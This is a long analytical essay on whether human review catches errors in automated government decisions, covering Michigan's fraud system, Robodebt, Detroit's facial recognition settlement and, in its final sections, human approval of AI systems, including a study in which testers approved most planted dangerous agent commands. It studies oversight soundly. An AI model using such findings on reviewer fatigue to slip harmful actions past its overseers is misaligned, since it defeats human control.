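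### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

Benefit fraud is easier to check afterward than flight risk, because wage records exist. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The system decided some cases automatically and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 of these fraud findings and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

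| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a higher error rate of 93 percent and reports a $20 million settlement for people the system had falsely accused.

The error rate in the table is almost 50% lower for cases involving investigators. The investigators may well have helped, but the two groups of cases also differed in other ways. Staff had been in contact with the claimant in the cases involving investigators, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), so those findings rested on more information. The computer may also have referred a different kind of case to investigators.

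To explain the gap by themselves, the investigators would have had to stop about 86 percent of the wrong cases they received. This assumes that 85 of every 100 cases were wrong, as in the other group, and that the investigators upheld all 15 correct ones. If 44 percent of their fraud findings were wrong, they upheld about 12 wrong cases along with those 15 and stopped the other 73. The officers at the screens in London's face recognition trials managed a catch rate of 53 percent at most. It seems more likely that the investigators received better cases. The number of referrals they dropped would help to settle this, but the agency re-examined only cases that ended in a penalty.

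Reversal isn't a perfect measure of error either. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The agency also left out 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal.

Even with those allowances, investigators had handled about 9,900 findings that the agency could not defend two years later. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals. In 72 percent of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of the claim, so an honest claim would look fraudulent.

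Averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator could therefore have read the file closely, done the arithmetic correctly and still accused an innocent person. This isn't automation bias, and it need not be rubber-stamping. Unlike Allegheny County's hotline staff, Michigan's investigators didn't have the missing information in their files. They needed wage records for each week, which only the employer had, but the agency's practice allowed them to decide cases without those records.

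Most of the remaining reversals came from information the agency did not have when it first decided. In 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent, it had received relevant information after deciding but had never gone back to it.

Since August 2015 only trained staff have made fraud findings in Michigan, but errors have continued. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure covers every kind of decision, not just fraud findings. The error rate among all decisions was probably much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

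### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used the same kind of averaging on a far larger scale. It had long compared the income people reported with what their employers reported to the tax office. When the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the computer divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, and the agency demanded repayment unless the person could prove the result wrong. Some people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

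The agency had investigated around 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the new system sent about that many letters a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not prove that someone owed a debt. By the time a judge approved a settlement in 2021, the agency had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

Removing the officers clearly made this possible, if only because staff could not have investigated so many cases. But the scheme also stopped collecting payslips and made recipients prove the error at the same time. Michigan's experience suggests that having an officer approve each averaged figure would have achieved little. The older process protected people because someone obtained evidence that the computer didn't have.

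### Workload, missing reasons and unequal effort

Lack of time is the most common explanation for why staff accept almost every score. It fits Poland, but it fits ICE less well. According to DHS OIG, officers had to work through up to 178 questions with each migrant, which added 15 to 30 minutes to an interview, and the levels of review could add several hours. Yet officers overrode more than a quarter of the recommendations in the same period. Busy offices could delay the formal assessment for up to five days. Officers there made an informal judgment first, so an officer who had already decided to detain someone didn't need extra time to reject a recommendation to release.

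Heavy workloads can also leave staff with no output to review. RisCanvi assessments are valid for six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff hadn't done one or it had expired. In Michigan, where review is mandatory, the agency's director told lawmakers that the system tends to flag more claims than staff can investigate, which can delay payment, according to BridgeDetroit. An unemployed person with a valid claim then waits for money because of a false flag, even if the reviewer eventually rejects the flag.

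A reviewer who doesn't know why a machine flagged a case has trouble showing that the flag is wrong. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and lack of Dutch nationality raised the score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff had to check the highest-scoring applications by hand without being told why the model had selected them. Officials might have objected if they had seen that nationality raised a family's score, but they could only search the file for something wrong.

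Many files contain a minor fault, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. For years, the tax authority read the law so strictly that such a fault could oblige parents to repay a whole year's benefits. Officials who searched hard enough for independent evidence could therefore find grounds to act against many honest families. This could make a bad flag seem right, because officials didn't search the files of unflagged families as hard. The model was only one part of the affair, which ruined thousands of families and led the government to resign in January 2021. Investigators had also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency.

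The people affected could sometimes give the reviewer missing information if they knew their score. A woman who learned that the police had rated her low risk, for example, might tell them about a threat she hadn't thought to mention. But only 35 percent of the women Eticas interviewed about VioGén knew their risk score.

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes a year of freedom of information requests about how it works. The training manuals that the Home Office eventually released suggest that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. According to a *Guardian* report from November 2024, an official who agrees with a recommendation clicks a button and confirms that other systems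 are up to date, while one who disagrees must tick boxes for the reasons and write an explanation.

Privacy International, a London campaign group, complained to the data protection regulator in August 2025. In its summary, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the group says that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and don't know enough about the tools to challenge them. According to *Computer Weekly*, the group also argues that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept IPIC's recommendations. The Home Office told the *Guardian* that a human remains responsible for each decision.

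This evidence shows only how the screen is designed. We would need an acceptance rate to know how the design affects caseworkers. Outsiders can't easily find out more. When someone requested the material the Home Office had redacted from its documents about IPIC, the regulator, the ICO, ruled that the department could withhold it to protect immigration controls.

ICE's records show that officers rejected most recommendations to release even though they had to explain every disagreement in writing, which suggests that extra effort doesn't stop a determined reviewer. It probably deters a caseworker with a mild doubt and a long queue more. That caseworker's objections may be the most worth hearing, because an official who is certain will object anyway. An agency can learn from the written explanations why staff reject its scores, but if only those who reject them have to explain, it learns nothing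 about why the others accepted.

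## Which changes to review make it work better?

Detroit is the best place to see whether stricter rules improve human review. Its police wrongly arrested at least three people after facial recognition matches. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by one of them, Robert Williams, by agreeing to a long list of changes, including many of those proposed for other agencies. The police also regularly publish the number of searches they run.

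### What Detroit agreed to

The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

| Stage | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Search | A usable still picture, and suspicion of a violent crime or a serious home invasion |
| Choosing a lead | Signatures from two examiners and a supervisor |
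| Photo lineup | Independent evidence against the suspect first. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect then shows the photographs one at a time |
| Arrest or warrant request | Independent evidence beyond the match and the lineup, and written approval from two commanding officers |
| Training | Yearly lessons on the rules for all officers, and lessons for detectives on how the software works and fails |
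| Past cases | An audit of arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023 |

The ban in Detroit's settlement on arrests without independent evidence is probably the most important change. The city already had a policy that a facial recognition match was only a lead, but a detective could count a witness's choice from a lineup as the other evidence. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police had received a similar warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. The settlement goes further by barring arrests based only on a match and a lineup identification.

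Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 shows the difference this could make. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how an investigator looking for a woman involved in a carjacking got 73 candidates from a search and narrowed them down to Woodruff. An analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked Woodruff from a lineup, a captain approved the warrant request, a prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate signed the warrant. Under the new rule, the detective would have needed more evidence. Police already had a promising lead. The day before the lineup, a man they had caught driving the stolen car told them that the woman was called Trinidad and was his Facebook friend.

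Another of the new terms would not have helped Woodruff. Detroit can no longer put a picture that came from a face search into a lineup, but her lineup already used a different photograph, a mug shot from 2015, and a lookalike still resembles the culprit in another photograph.

### Fewer searches or better review?

Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. They ran 28 in 2024. The department credits the policy changes that followed the settlement, but the fall may have started before them. The police chief had already announced new rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public (Fortune, 2024).

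BridgeDetroit's 2026 account of the city's misidentifications lists no wrongful arrest after the settlement, but this is very weak evidence that review got better. The outlet lists three cases between 2019 and 2023. If police ran about 100 searches in each of those years, about one search in 170 led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to 0.2 wrongful arrests on average, and Detroit would have had about an 80 percent chance of seeing none even if its reviewers hadn't improved.

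The share of searches that produced a lead is slightly more informative. In 2020 about 60 percent of 115 requests produced one, but the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows one lead from nine searches that year. If the true share were still 60 percent, a result that low would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Examiners may have become more willing to say that nobody on the list matches. But detectives may also have saved the software for harder cases with worse pictures, and examiners may have searched a smaller database. Under the settlement, examiners must start with mug shots and get a supervisor's approval before asking the state police to search further. The software had matched Williams to an old driver's license photograph.

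The Detroit Police Department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often a facial recognition search led to an arrest or conviction. It confirmed that it had finished the audit of past cases but did not immediately provide a summary. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that broke the policy in the year up to 5 April, but a search that follows the policy can still identify the wrong person.

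These figures don't count the correct leads that police lose by searching less. Detroit went from roughly 69 leads a year to one, and some of the lost leads would have pointed to people who had committed robberies or murders. Whether the city is better off depends on how many of those crimes detectives solved in other ways.

Police can also arrest the wrong person without a face search. Detroit officers arrested LaDonna Crutchfield in January 2024, five months before the settlement. Her lawsuit alleges that they used facial recognition. The department denies this but admits the arrest was false, according to the television station WXYZ. Trellis' *Wrongful Arrest Sparks Legal Battle Over Facial Recognition Software* reports that her age and height didn't fit the suspect's, and that police say a partial license plate led them to her. If the police account is right, a rule requiring independent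 evidence only after face matches would not have protected her.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss half of all wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, the second catches half of what the first missed, and a quarter of the wrong matches pass.

Face matches are unlikely to work like that because a close lookalike may fool anyone. Suppose that 45 of 100 wrong matches would fool every reviewer, and that each reviewer misses five of the other 55 at random. Each reviewer still misses half of the 100. But the second reviewer can catch only the five easier ones that the first missed, so about 45 wrong matches pass both reviews.

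In general, if each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

When m is one-half, this is 25 percent if r is 0 and 50 percent if r is 1. In the lookalike example, r is about 0.8.

A second reviewer also rejects some correct matches that the first accepted. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong. Each reviewer rejects 5 percent of the correct matches at random, and both must approve a match for it to be accepted. In the last row, acting on a wrong match counts as ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

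| | No review | One reviewer | Two, independent mistakes | Two, fooled by the same lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches accepted | 100 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Correct matches rejected | 0 | 45 | 88 | 88 |
| Total errors | 100 | 95 | 113 | 133 |
| Weighted harm | 1,000 | 545 | 338 | about 540 |

A second reviewer reduces the weighted harm by more than a third if the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but by almost nothing if they make the same mistakes, even though the agency pays them both.

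The EU's two-person rule requires each person to verify the identification separately. That should stop the second from copying the first, but both can still mistake the same lookalike for the suspect if they compare the same pictures. The rule would protect people better if one reviewer had to check something other than the face, such as the candidate's height or where they were that day. A person's resemblance to the suspect has little to do with whether they have an alibi, so the two reviewers' mistakes would be much closer to independent.

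The little field evidence that exists suggests that different reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Three members of Detroit's police intelligence unit approved the match to Woodruff. In London's trials, officers who received alerts on handheld devices never rejected a match that the control room had accepted. But Woodruff's case is known only because everyone who reviewed the match missed the error, and the London officers may have known the control room's decision.

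### Deciding first and giving reasons

Reviewers could record their own opinion before they see the algorithm's recommendation. A judge, for instance, would write down whether to release a defendant and then open the risk score. Committing to a view first may make the judge less likely to drift toward the score and more likely to notice a disagreement that needs explaining. Green calls this promising and cites experiments in which it improved how people worked with algorithms. Those experiments don't establish that the benefit lasts through months of routine cases.

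Deciding before seeing the score can also make reviewers stubborn. An immigration officer who has already decided to detain someone can easily dismiss a recommendation to release. An early opinion reduces the influence of both wrong and right scores, so the practice suits reviewers whose own judgment is good. It would at least let an agency measure how often the score changes a reviewer's mind, which can't be learned from ordinary override logs.

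In photo searches, the reviewer can't form an opinion before seeing the machine's output, because the machine supplies the candidates. An examiner could still write down the features visible in the suspect's picture before opening the candidate list. A second examiner could then review the whole list without knowing which face the first chose. If the second chose a different face, or none, the disagreement would show that the match was doubtful, which might be missed if the second examiner were only asked to confirm one name.

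Agencies that ask for written reasons usually ask only reviewers who reject an output, which makes accepting it easier. Asking for reasons whether they accept or reject it removes that incentive and leaves a record for auditors. Detroit now does something close to this. Its form has boxes for the further evidence that justified an arrest, such as a DNA match, fingerprints, phone records or witness statements, and two commanding officers must then mark the request as approved or denied.

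This is better than asking an officer to explain why a match looks convincing, because an officer who is shown a lookalike can easily write a sincere and detailed answer. But a busy officer can tick "witness statements" without much thought. Green lists written justification and supervisors' approval of overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, and Detroit had only one lead in 2025, which is too few to judge whether its form works.

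### Explanations, training and feedback

The experiments that Green reviews mostly contradict lawmakers' common assumption that explanations of an algorithm's recommendations help reviewers catch more errors. In some, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, showing people a model's inner workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

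*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which participants received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them recognize the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average. People can know that advice is biased and still not know the right answer.

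These results concern explanations of how a model reaches its predictions. An agency can also show reviewers the facts that went into an output, which might help more when one of those facts is wrong. A judge who sees that a score includes a burglary conviction can ask whether the defendant has one. Detroit's new lead reports must similarly describe flaws in the suspect's picture and any changes the examiner made to it, and state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If the software returned one old photograph but not four newer ones of the same person, a detective has good reason to doubt the match.

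The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score. A confidence score could help if it showed how often outputs with that score are right, which the similarity scores from face searches don't.

Training has a mixed record at best. Green reports that it reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and it's unclear from the passport tests whether training helps people compare faces. Detroit's training covers picture quality, how a search works and the evidence that the software is less accurate for people with darker skin. This may stop officers from submitting pictures too poor to use, but it won't make them better at telling two similar strangers apart.

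Feedback on past decisions looks more promising than explanation. In the experiment Walter describes, people who learned the results of their past decisions made better decisions and became better at recognizing bias. Practice without feedback may not be enough, because a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of using the algorithm.

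Live facial recognition can give reviewers quick feedback, because officers on the street soon find out who the person is. That may be one reason London's reviewers caught more wrong matches as the trials went on. Most other reviewers, including bail judges, rarely learn whether they were right. Walter also expects feedback to work best when the algorithm, the task, the data and the reviewer stay the same, but agencies update their software and move their staff.

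### Time and authority

The passport experiments suggest that more time does little to help a reviewer who has only photographs to compare. Extra time helps when the reviewer can use it to get independent evidence, as Allegheny County's hotline staff did when they opened a family's records. An agency that gives detectives another hour per match should therefore tell them what they must look up.

Reviewers need the power to act on the errors they find. When the detective in Woodruff's case saw her at the detention center, she realized at once that police had the wrong woman. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her arm, unlike the suspect in the video. But there was a valid warrant, and the detective said she had no authority to decide whether Woodruff stayed in custody. She tried but failed to reach the prosecutor's office, and when she told the magistrate, he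 or she replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left on bond that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stayed in place for almost three more weeks.

Better training would not have helped Woodruff at that point, because the detective already knew the arrest was a mistake. Detroit's settlement adds approvals before an arrest, which may keep a warrant like hers from reaching a magistrate. A rule letting detectives release someone when they find clear proof of a mistake would have helped her more that day.

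Committees can lack authority too. The EDPS describes a case from 2020 in which England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The EDPS also suggests having the system refer cases it handles badly to a person. A benefits system could do this when a claimant's declared income conflicts with official records. Reviewers would then spend more of their time on cases where errors are likely, but the system would catch only the kinds of problems its designers foresaw. Michigan's fraud system referred many cases to investigators, who still upheld thousands of bad findings because they lacked weekly wage records.

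### Planting known errors

An agency could make all of these changes and still not know how many errors its reviewers catch. Some people try to judge review by the override rate, which is how often staff disagree with the machine. Green notes that guidance from European and British data protection authorities treats decisions as solely automated if staff agree with the machine too often. A manager who follows this guidance may push staff to disagree more, even when the machine is right.

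A better method is to plant known errors among the real cases, which is easy to do with photo searches. A tester submits a picture of a volunteer who isn't in the database, so everyone on the candidate list is wrong. If the examiner puts forward a name, the tester records a miss and stops the case before a detective sees it. This test measures the catch rate. Testers can also plant pictures of people who are in the database to measure the false rejection rate, which is how often examiners reject the right face. Telling examiners how they did gives them the feedback that Walter recommends.

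Planting false risk scores in open cases could hurt someone. An agency could instead alter the scores in closed cases and mix those cases into training exercises, though staff might take more care in training than they usually do.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate the catch rate well. If examiners catch 10 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40 to 60 percent. Examiners at a force like Detroit's, with nine real searches a year, would spend most of their search time on fake ones. It would make more sense to test the Michigan State Police examiners, who run searches for agencies across the state.

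Walter wants the EU to require tests of human oversight for every high-risk use of AI. The simplest tests would compare the outcomes of decisions that people reviewed with those the machine would have produced alone. The Parliament Magazine article goes further, proposing randomized trials as part of the checks a system must pass before sale. Both proposals came before the EU adopted the AI Act, whose article on human oversight does not require such tests.

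They also disagree about what to do when human review fails. Walter proposes that the law limit or even prohibit human oversight where it makes decisions worse. The magazine article's proposal is to keep the system out of use in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. Keeping the system out of use seems safer if it is inaccurate, while limiting oversight seems safer if the system is accurate and its reviewers mostly reject correct outputs.

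### Does the requirement protect bad tools?

Green also argues that requiring review helps faulty tools win approval and shifts blame to front-line staff. This objection stands even if an agency improves its reviewers. Some evidence from Detroit supports it, and some contradicts it.

The city bought its face recognition software in 2017 for $1 million and used it for almost two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the city also failed to train officers in the dangers of misusing it. After Williams's arrest, the police chief nevertheless blamed a bad investigation and pointed out that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Green adds that the chief had admitted the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. A high figure is to be expected, since nearly every face on a candidate list is wrong even when a search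 goes well. But it means the department was relying almost entirely on its reviewers, whom it hadn't prepared for the job.

Woodruff's lawsuit also came to focus on one officer. In November 2024, both sides agreed to a court order that removed the city from the case, leaving the detective as the only defendant. In August 2025, the judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the detective because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the lawyer planned to appeal. At least six officials had approved the match or the warrant, and the court held none of them liable. The parties' own choices contributed to that result, so the review requirement does not fully explain it.

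Williams sued the city and the police chief as well as the detective, and the settlement requires two commanding officers to sign off before any arrest that follows a facial recognition match. A review rule can therefore shift responsibility to senior people if it names them. Stricter review also seems to have made Detroit's police use the software much less, which counts against the idea that review mainly makes tools easier to keep using.

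Green could reply that the police still have the software. Williams most wanted them to stop using it, but Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that this demand made no progress. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls any police use of the technology "deeply problematic" but the new rules "best-in-the-nation". A police chief could defend the software by quoting only the second phrase.

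Elsewhere, the evidence that review helps tools gain approval consists mostly of officials' arguments. Allegheny County said its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their discretion. The county was partly right, since staff did make up for many wrong scores. Proving Green's charge would require a case in which officials accepted a tool only because a person would check its output. *Loomis* comes closest, because the court made judges' discretion a condition of using the score.

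### Proof and public approval before deployment

Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm for important decisions before it starts, a process he calls institutional oversight. He explicitly rejects simply removing human oversight, although Walter says Green wants to abandon it altogether.

Under Green's proposal, the agency would first write a public report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however well they worked. For other uses, whether the algorithm is appropriate would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires individual judgment.

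| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who will use the tool, and monitoring after it goes live. The starting assumption would be that review doesn't work. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which departments must get the city council's approval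 for surveillance technology after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as they do for new regulations.

A small police department can't afford to run experiments on its own detectives, and if it has only five, they would be too few to give reliable results. A state could test a tool once for all its departments, but Green himself cites evidence that staff respond to algorithms differently depending on local details. Experiments with the public could also mislead. Students' scores would have predicted the ordinary passport officers' scores almost perfectly but the specialists' very badly. When the software changes, as London's has, the agency may have to repeat the tests.

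Large agencies have less of an excuse for not testing their tools, as the two randomized trials in child protection show. The tools helped in both trials, which is also a reason not to wait too long. If a tool would reduce injuries to children, delaying it for testing means that some preventable injuries will happen. An agency could limit that harm by introducing the tool for a randomly chosen half of its cases and measuring the results, though Green's rule as written requires evidence before deployment.

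Public approval may not catch technical problems. Green admits that getting robust public participation is an open challenge, and in Detroit public approval wasn't enough. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved its first facial recognition policy in 2019, amid intense public criticism. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required an analyst and a supervisor to verify each match, and forbade arrests based on a match alone. Woodruff was arrested more than three years later. The board had approved the review process without the evidence Green would demand, such as a test of how often analysts and supervisors caught a wrong match.

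## What this evidence implies for human approval of more capable AI

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, urged governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants an international agreement built on four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The first is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Under the rules on face matches and risk scores, an officer or a judge must similarly notice an error and have the power to stop it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more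 powerful systems.

States have tried human approval of individual outputs more than any other kind of control over AI. Checking those outputs gets harder when the system is better at the job than the person checking it. A government could also shut a system down or forbid some uses of it, and Burnham didn't ask for a person to approve everything an AI system does.

### Reviewing a machine that is better at the job

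The condition set out earlier requires the catch rate to be more than 9 times the false rejection rate if the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, more than 99 times at 1 percent, and more than 999 times at 0.1 percent.

A reviewer can meet this condition without being better than the machine. Someone who couldn't plan delivery routes for 50 vans can still see that one route crosses a closed bridge. But when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, the reviewer's own accuracy limits what review can achieve.

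In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of an AI system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. According to *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. Software answers from the full case record and makes up realistic results for tests that aren't in it. The system diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases correctly, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Physicians scored 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

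Suppose a physician with reference materials reviews the system's answers by making their own diagnosis and overruling the system whenever the two differ. Out of 100 hard cases, the system gets 17 wrong and the physician gets 36 right. Even if those 36 include all 17 that the system got wrong, which is a very generous assumption, the physician agrees with the system on only 19 of the 83 cases it got right and overrules it on the other 64. The review corrects 17 errors and introduces 64. The physician's catch rate is 100 percent and their false rejection rate is 77 percent, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio would have to be about 4.9 for the review to correct as many errors as it introduces.

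Doctors reviewing the system would probably do better than that. They may recognize a correct answer they hadn't thought of, or spot a test result that the system ignored. The study didn't measure this, because the physicians worked on the cases alone. The comparison also somewhat overstates the system's advantage. Park, citing TechCrunch, points out that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or whole teams handle such cases in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

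Even so, the gap is much wider than any in the courts. Most of the 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made things worse by overruling a simple points score that was only a mediocre predictor. People are unlikely to do better at choosing when to overrule a system that outperforms them by more than 30 percentage points.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled earlier experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together (370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work). On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did best when people outperformed the AI, and when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image.

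This comparison is demanding because it sets the combination against the better partner in each experiment. A combination can do worse than the better partner and still beat the weaker one. But the better partner is the right comparison for an agency deciding whether to add a human reviewer to a system that already outperforms its staff, and the meta-analysis gives that agency little reason to expect a gain.

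The experiments all used AI from before 2025, and people have since had more practice with much better systems. More recent research is also more hopeful. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models of about 2,100 written cases. Groups of both people and AI models were significantly more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. People and AI models made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out.

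The two findings are compatible because the groups had a different task from a reviewer's. In a group, each member contributes a diagnosis and a rule combines them, so nobody has to judge when to trust the AI. A reviewer sees the AI's answer first and then decides alone whether to accept it. In the meta-analysis, people probably lost much of the benefit at that step, by deferring to the AI when it was wrong and overruling it when it was right.

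An agency could therefore have its staff and the software answer independently, then combine the two answers by a fixed rule tested on past cases. The more the software outperformed the staff, the less the agency would gain from this, because a good rule would give the staff's answers less weight. It would also be an odd kind of human control, since officials could no longer overrule the result, and it would presumably not satisfy many laws on human review.

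### Rare and grave actions

The diagnosis example counted every error equally, but some wrong actions are far worse than others. Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 actions, 1 percent of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones. That reviewer is good by the standards of the field evidence, but is only 25 times as likely to reject a wrong action as a right one. To reject more wrong actions than right ones, the reviewer would need a ratio above 99.

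| | A wrong action is as bad as a needless refusal | A wrong action is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no review | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harm with review | 248 | 1,198 |
| Harm if the agency refuses every action | 9,900 | 9,900 |

This reviewer more than doubles the harm for routine actions but, with the same skill, reduces it by two-fifths for more serious ones. The reviewer reduces harm only when a wrong action is more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal.

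A veto can therefore be worth keeping for the actions that would do the most damage, even if the agency would do better without overrides in ordinary cases. Cutting off a disabled person's benefits is a plausible example, because rightly stopping the payments a few days late costs little, while wrongly stopping them may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Sending a reminder letter does not justify a veto. As the machine improves, fewer actions justify one. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer in the table helps only where a wrong action is at least 40 times as bad as a refusal.

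This depends on a refusal doing little harm, which isn't always the case. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis of a fast-moving infection can seriously harm the patient. The calculations also depend on the reviewer's skill staying the same however many requests arrive, which recent evidence on AI agents contradicts.

### Do people read what AI agents ask them to approve?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files on someone's computer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally required its user's permission before each of these steps. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

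Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Like other agreement rates, that figure is weak evidence on its own, because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid for a study with planted errors, in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

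The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. Early in a session they caught about 17 percent, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5 percent. London's officers did much better in the face recognition trials, but a programmer may get more requests in one session than those officers had alerts to review in all six trials.

The catch rate among ordinary users could be higher or lower. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

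The figures allow a rough test of whether such review is worth having. If dangerous commands are rare, nearly all of the 3 percent of commands that users reject are safe, so users reject about 3 percent of safe commands. They are then about 4.5 times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a safe one. If all errors were equally bad, this review would do more good than harm only if more than 18 percent of the agent's commands were dangerous, and nobody would use an agent with that error rate.

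But deleting a company's database is far worse than making the agent try again. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each needless rejection wastes a minute, and each request takes five seconds to read. Review then saves time if a dangerous command would set work back by more than about 14 hours. With the 5 percent catch rate from late in a session, the threshold rises to about 38 hours. Careless review is therefore still worthwhile, but mainly for commands that could do serious damage. Some of the rejected commands may have been safe but not what the user wanted. If so, rejecting them wasn't an error, and review is slightly more useful than estimated here.

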